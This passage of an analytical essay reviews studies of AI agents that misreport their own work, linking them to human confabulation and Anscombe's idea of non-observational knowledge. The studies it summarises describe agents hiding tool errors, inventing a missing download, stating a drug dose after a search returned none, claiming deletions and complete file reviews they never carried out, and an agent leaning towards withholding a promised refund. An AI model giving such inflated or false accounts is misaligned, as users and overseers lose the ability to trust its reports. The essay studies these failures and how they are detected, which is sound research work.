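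"Dishonest" is a questionable label for some of these responses. Under the deployment prompt, 59 of the 97 responses labeled dishonest involved redacted or corrupted values, and the label applies even when a model simply passes such a value on. A user who reads "The balance is [REDACTED]" can see that the balance is missing. The label also applies when a model interprets missing data as "none", which is sometimes correct for an empty search result.

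The zeros in the table also suggest misreading more than deception. A model that wanted to hide its failures would have at least as much reason to hide an error message as an empty field, although it might prefer cases it could later claim were mistakes. "Unsupported" would describe the responses without implying a motive. The labels also call for some caution, because the model that assigned them belongs to the same family as the one it judged, and the only human check was one person reviewing 30 of them.

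### When the agent has seen the failure

Models don't always report errors so reliably. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 tasks to agents built on 11 models. In some tasks, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but every tool for reading it returned an error. On average, the models answered in 62.5 percent of cases without mentioning the errors. In other tasks, the agent had to download a document that didn't exist, and in 45 percent of cases it created a fake one and passed it off as the download.

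Guo and colleagues' tasks made it easier to hide a failure. The agents could often guess a plausible answer, and many instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from several options. When the researchers removed the format requirement, one DeepSeek model's rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent. A person filling in a form with no place to report that a file wouldn't open might also choose one of the listed answers.

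In some logs, the agent's false report cannot have been an honest mistake. In one, the agent searched for the dose of a drug, received the output "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a similar run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while trying to clear out an email account. It had deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

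Guo and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it makes the task look more successful than it was, whatever the agent believed, so these agents didn't necessarily lie. They suggest that an agent may treat an error in the middle of a long task as a minor glitch, and that deception in this sense can arise without any aim to deceive.

Researchers can sometimes find out more by examining a model's internal activity. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes a tool that returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Internal activity associated with deception made the researchers suspect that the model was lying. But when they traced where the number came from, they found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and had used that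 result instead of the tool's output.

The false report therefore seems to have begun as a mistake, but after writing "491", the model showed internal signs of recognising that the statement was misleading. If a person misspeaks, notices and deliberately leaves the error uncorrected, the mistake becomes something close to a lie. We can miss such a change if we give the whole report a single label.

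Written reasoning can also be strong evidence. In a simulated vending business, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund but did not send it. It considered telling her that the refund "was processed", rejected this as dishonest, and then leaned towards not paying her. If it had sent that message, the log would have contained the false statement, the agent's knowledge that it was false, and its reason for making it. As it is, the reasoning that Anthropic quotes is better evidence of a broken promise than of a lie.

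### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

All these failures happened in tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work, with 355,942 tool calls in total. To compare a plan, a log and a report, they sorted every planned step, tool call and claim into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising the work, and other. Each record then becomes a sequence of types. The divergence between a plan $P$ and a log $L$ is

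$$
\text{Div}(P,L)=1-\frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}
$$

where $|P|$ is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, with or without other steps in between. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every type of step in the planned order.

They also measured omission, the share of tool calls that no claim in the report refers to, and "repair", which is positive if the report $R$ resembles the plan more than the log:

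$$
\text{Rep}=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|}-\frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}
$$

Suppose an agent plans to read the billing code, fix a rounding error and run the tests. It reads two files, edits two files and stops. It then reports, "I fixed the rounding error and ran the tests."

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, write |
| Report | write, execute |

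The plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If the claim about the fix matches one of the four tool calls and the claim about the tests matches none, omission is 0.75. Both steps in the report occur in the plan, but only one occurs in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

In the real sessions, the average divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps. Developers were just as likely to change the code later whether or not the agent had kept to its plan, so divergence was not a sign of bad work. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, which was partly unavoidable because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

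Reports resembled the plan more when the agent's actions departed further from it, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the whole plan occurs in the log in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan must also occur in the log, so repair can't be above zero. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents kept to their plans, their reports tracked the log, but the measure allows almost no other result. At high divergence, repair can be positive or not, so the positive values there are better evidence that reports shift back towards the plan.

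Sorting by type also hides some false claims. If the agent in the example had searched the test files instead of running them, the search could count as "execute". Divergence and repair would then both be 0, although the report would be just as false. In a similar real session, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through them.

The researchers had a language model check the agents' claims against the log to find out how often they were false. They checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 55. Agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36. They therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3 percent of claims had no support.

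They also decline to infer intent. An agent may make unsupported claims because training favours coherent stories, or because it uses its plan as an outline when it writes the summary. They think some of these claims describe "a state the agent may well have believed it reached". An agent might also rely on its plan if the harness has shortened the conversation and removed the details of what the agent did.

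### Claiming to have finished

Agents overstate their work even when no tool has failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for instance to audit a billing service's security. The files were small enough for each model to read at once. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent received even one line that occurred only in that file.

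In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4 percent ended in a misleading report. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5 percent. The prompt had asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, so their silence about unread files is hard to excuse.

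The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4 percent. So a user who relied on the false claim would also be more likely to overlook a real problem.

Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as a report that contradicts the evidence in the agent's context, so identifying it requires no judgement about intent. A false "ok" from a tool can't explain most of these reports, because no tool was set up to fail. Some could be unchecked assumptions, especially where an agent gave part of the work to subagents (other agents working under it) and repeated their claims. When the researchers required agents to use subagents, the agents covered more files, but 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, were still misleading.

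Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to overclaiming. A grader that sees only the final report may reward an agent for claiming to have finished as much as for finishing. They didn't test this explanation. They designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of success on failed tasks with the final state of simulated systems. In airline and retail customer service, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed runs, which was only about 6 percent of all runs. On everyday tasks such as email and shopping, older models that had to record their own success or failure recorded 75.8 percent of their failures as successes.

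In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was only 3 percent. This would be expected if agents lied only when they could not be caught, but also if they made honest mistakes, because a customer who sees that the phone still doesn't work can correct the agent before it writes its final message. Advani warns that the domains differ in other ways and that the figure is based on just 15 false claims.

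In customer service, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false claims, making one in 79 percent of its failures. In its reasoning, the model tended to explain why the action should have worked, and it didn't check whether it had. This looks more like an unchecked assumption than a lie, although the reasoning may not fully show what led to the claim.

A second language model isn't a dependable check on such reports. Advani tested how well five models could distinguish false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, largely because a confident closing message led them to judge that the agent had finished. A simple program based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but even that only flags suspicious reports, so someone still has to check the database.

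### Confabulation

People also give false accounts of what they did without lying. Doctors call it confabulation when a patient fills a gap in memory with an invented story and believes it. A man with severe amnesia who has been in hospital for weeks may say he spent yesterday at the office. Like Landry's patient, who thought his limb had moved, he describes what would normally have happened.

An overclaiming agent may do something similar. People who write up a review have usually read all the files, so a model that has learned from such reports may say it read them all whether or not it did. Unlike the man with amnesia, though, the agent often has a record of its tool calls in its context that contradicts what it reports.

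People can also invent the reasons for their actions. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues studied patients after surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. In one experiment, they showed a snowy scene to the half of a patient's brain that couldn't speak and a chicken's foot to the half that could. When he had to choose matching pictures, his left hand, which the silent half controlled, pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. The speaking half had seen the hand's choice but not the snow, and it gave a reason that fitted what it had seen.

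An agent that explains its own log may be in the same position as the speaking half of a split-brain patient's brain. The comparison is limited, though, because a story is a confabulation only if the speaker believes it. If a model has no beliefs about what it did earlier, its false report is neither a confabulation nor a lie.

### Knowing what one is doing

Confabulation is striking because people usually don't have to work out what they are doing. A woman at her desk can say, without watching her hand, that she is writing to her landlord. Anscombe called this knowledge "non-observational" and introduced it using the example of how people know some of their own movements. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's remarks on how we know the position of our limbs, which Anscombe extended to intentions.

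Many philosophers reject Anscombe's view that people must know what they are intentionally doing, as Frey (2016) notes in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*. Davidson's man making ten carbon copies is a well-known counterexample. It is also puzzling how the woman could know without looking that she is writing, since her pen might be dry. One answer is that she knows only her intention, and perhaps her movements, without looking, and has to observe the rest. Anscombe rejected this division. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, defends her by emphasising that an agent's knowledge of her own action is practical, unlike the knowledge an onlooker gets by watching.

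The division that Anscombe rejected fits the silent failure well. An agent might know without checking that it is requesting a payment of $2,000, but it would have to check the ledger to know that it has paid. On Anscombe's view, the agent can't know that it is paying if no payment is taking place, however confident its report is.

It is doubtful that an agent has even the first kind of knowledge. After making a tool call, it relies on its input to find out what it did, much as Anscombe's detective could read his own notes on the shopper. If someone had altered the text, it could mislead the agent about its own actions.

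Two experiments suggest that models have some information beyond the visible text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they also added the matching concept to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model said the word was intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on something else in the model.

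*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a related test with open-ended questions. The model stored an intended topic while it read the question. When the researchers replaced this topic with a different one, the model reported that someone else had written the beginning of its answer, although the model had written the whole answer.

These models seem to compare what they wrote with what they were about to write. This comparison is closer to knowing one's intention than reading a log is, but it is easy to manipulate, and both experiments concern the model's own words within a short exchange. Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no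 better than those of other models.

The same text produces the same internal state unless somebody interferes with the model, so even an agent that could reliably sense what it had been going to write wouldn't have a second record of events. Its state can, however, contain information about what the model tends to do after such a text, which an investigator can't get from the text alone. The agent may therefore have something besides the log to go on when a user asks whether it meant to send $2,000, but it still has to check the ledger to find out whether the supplier has the money.
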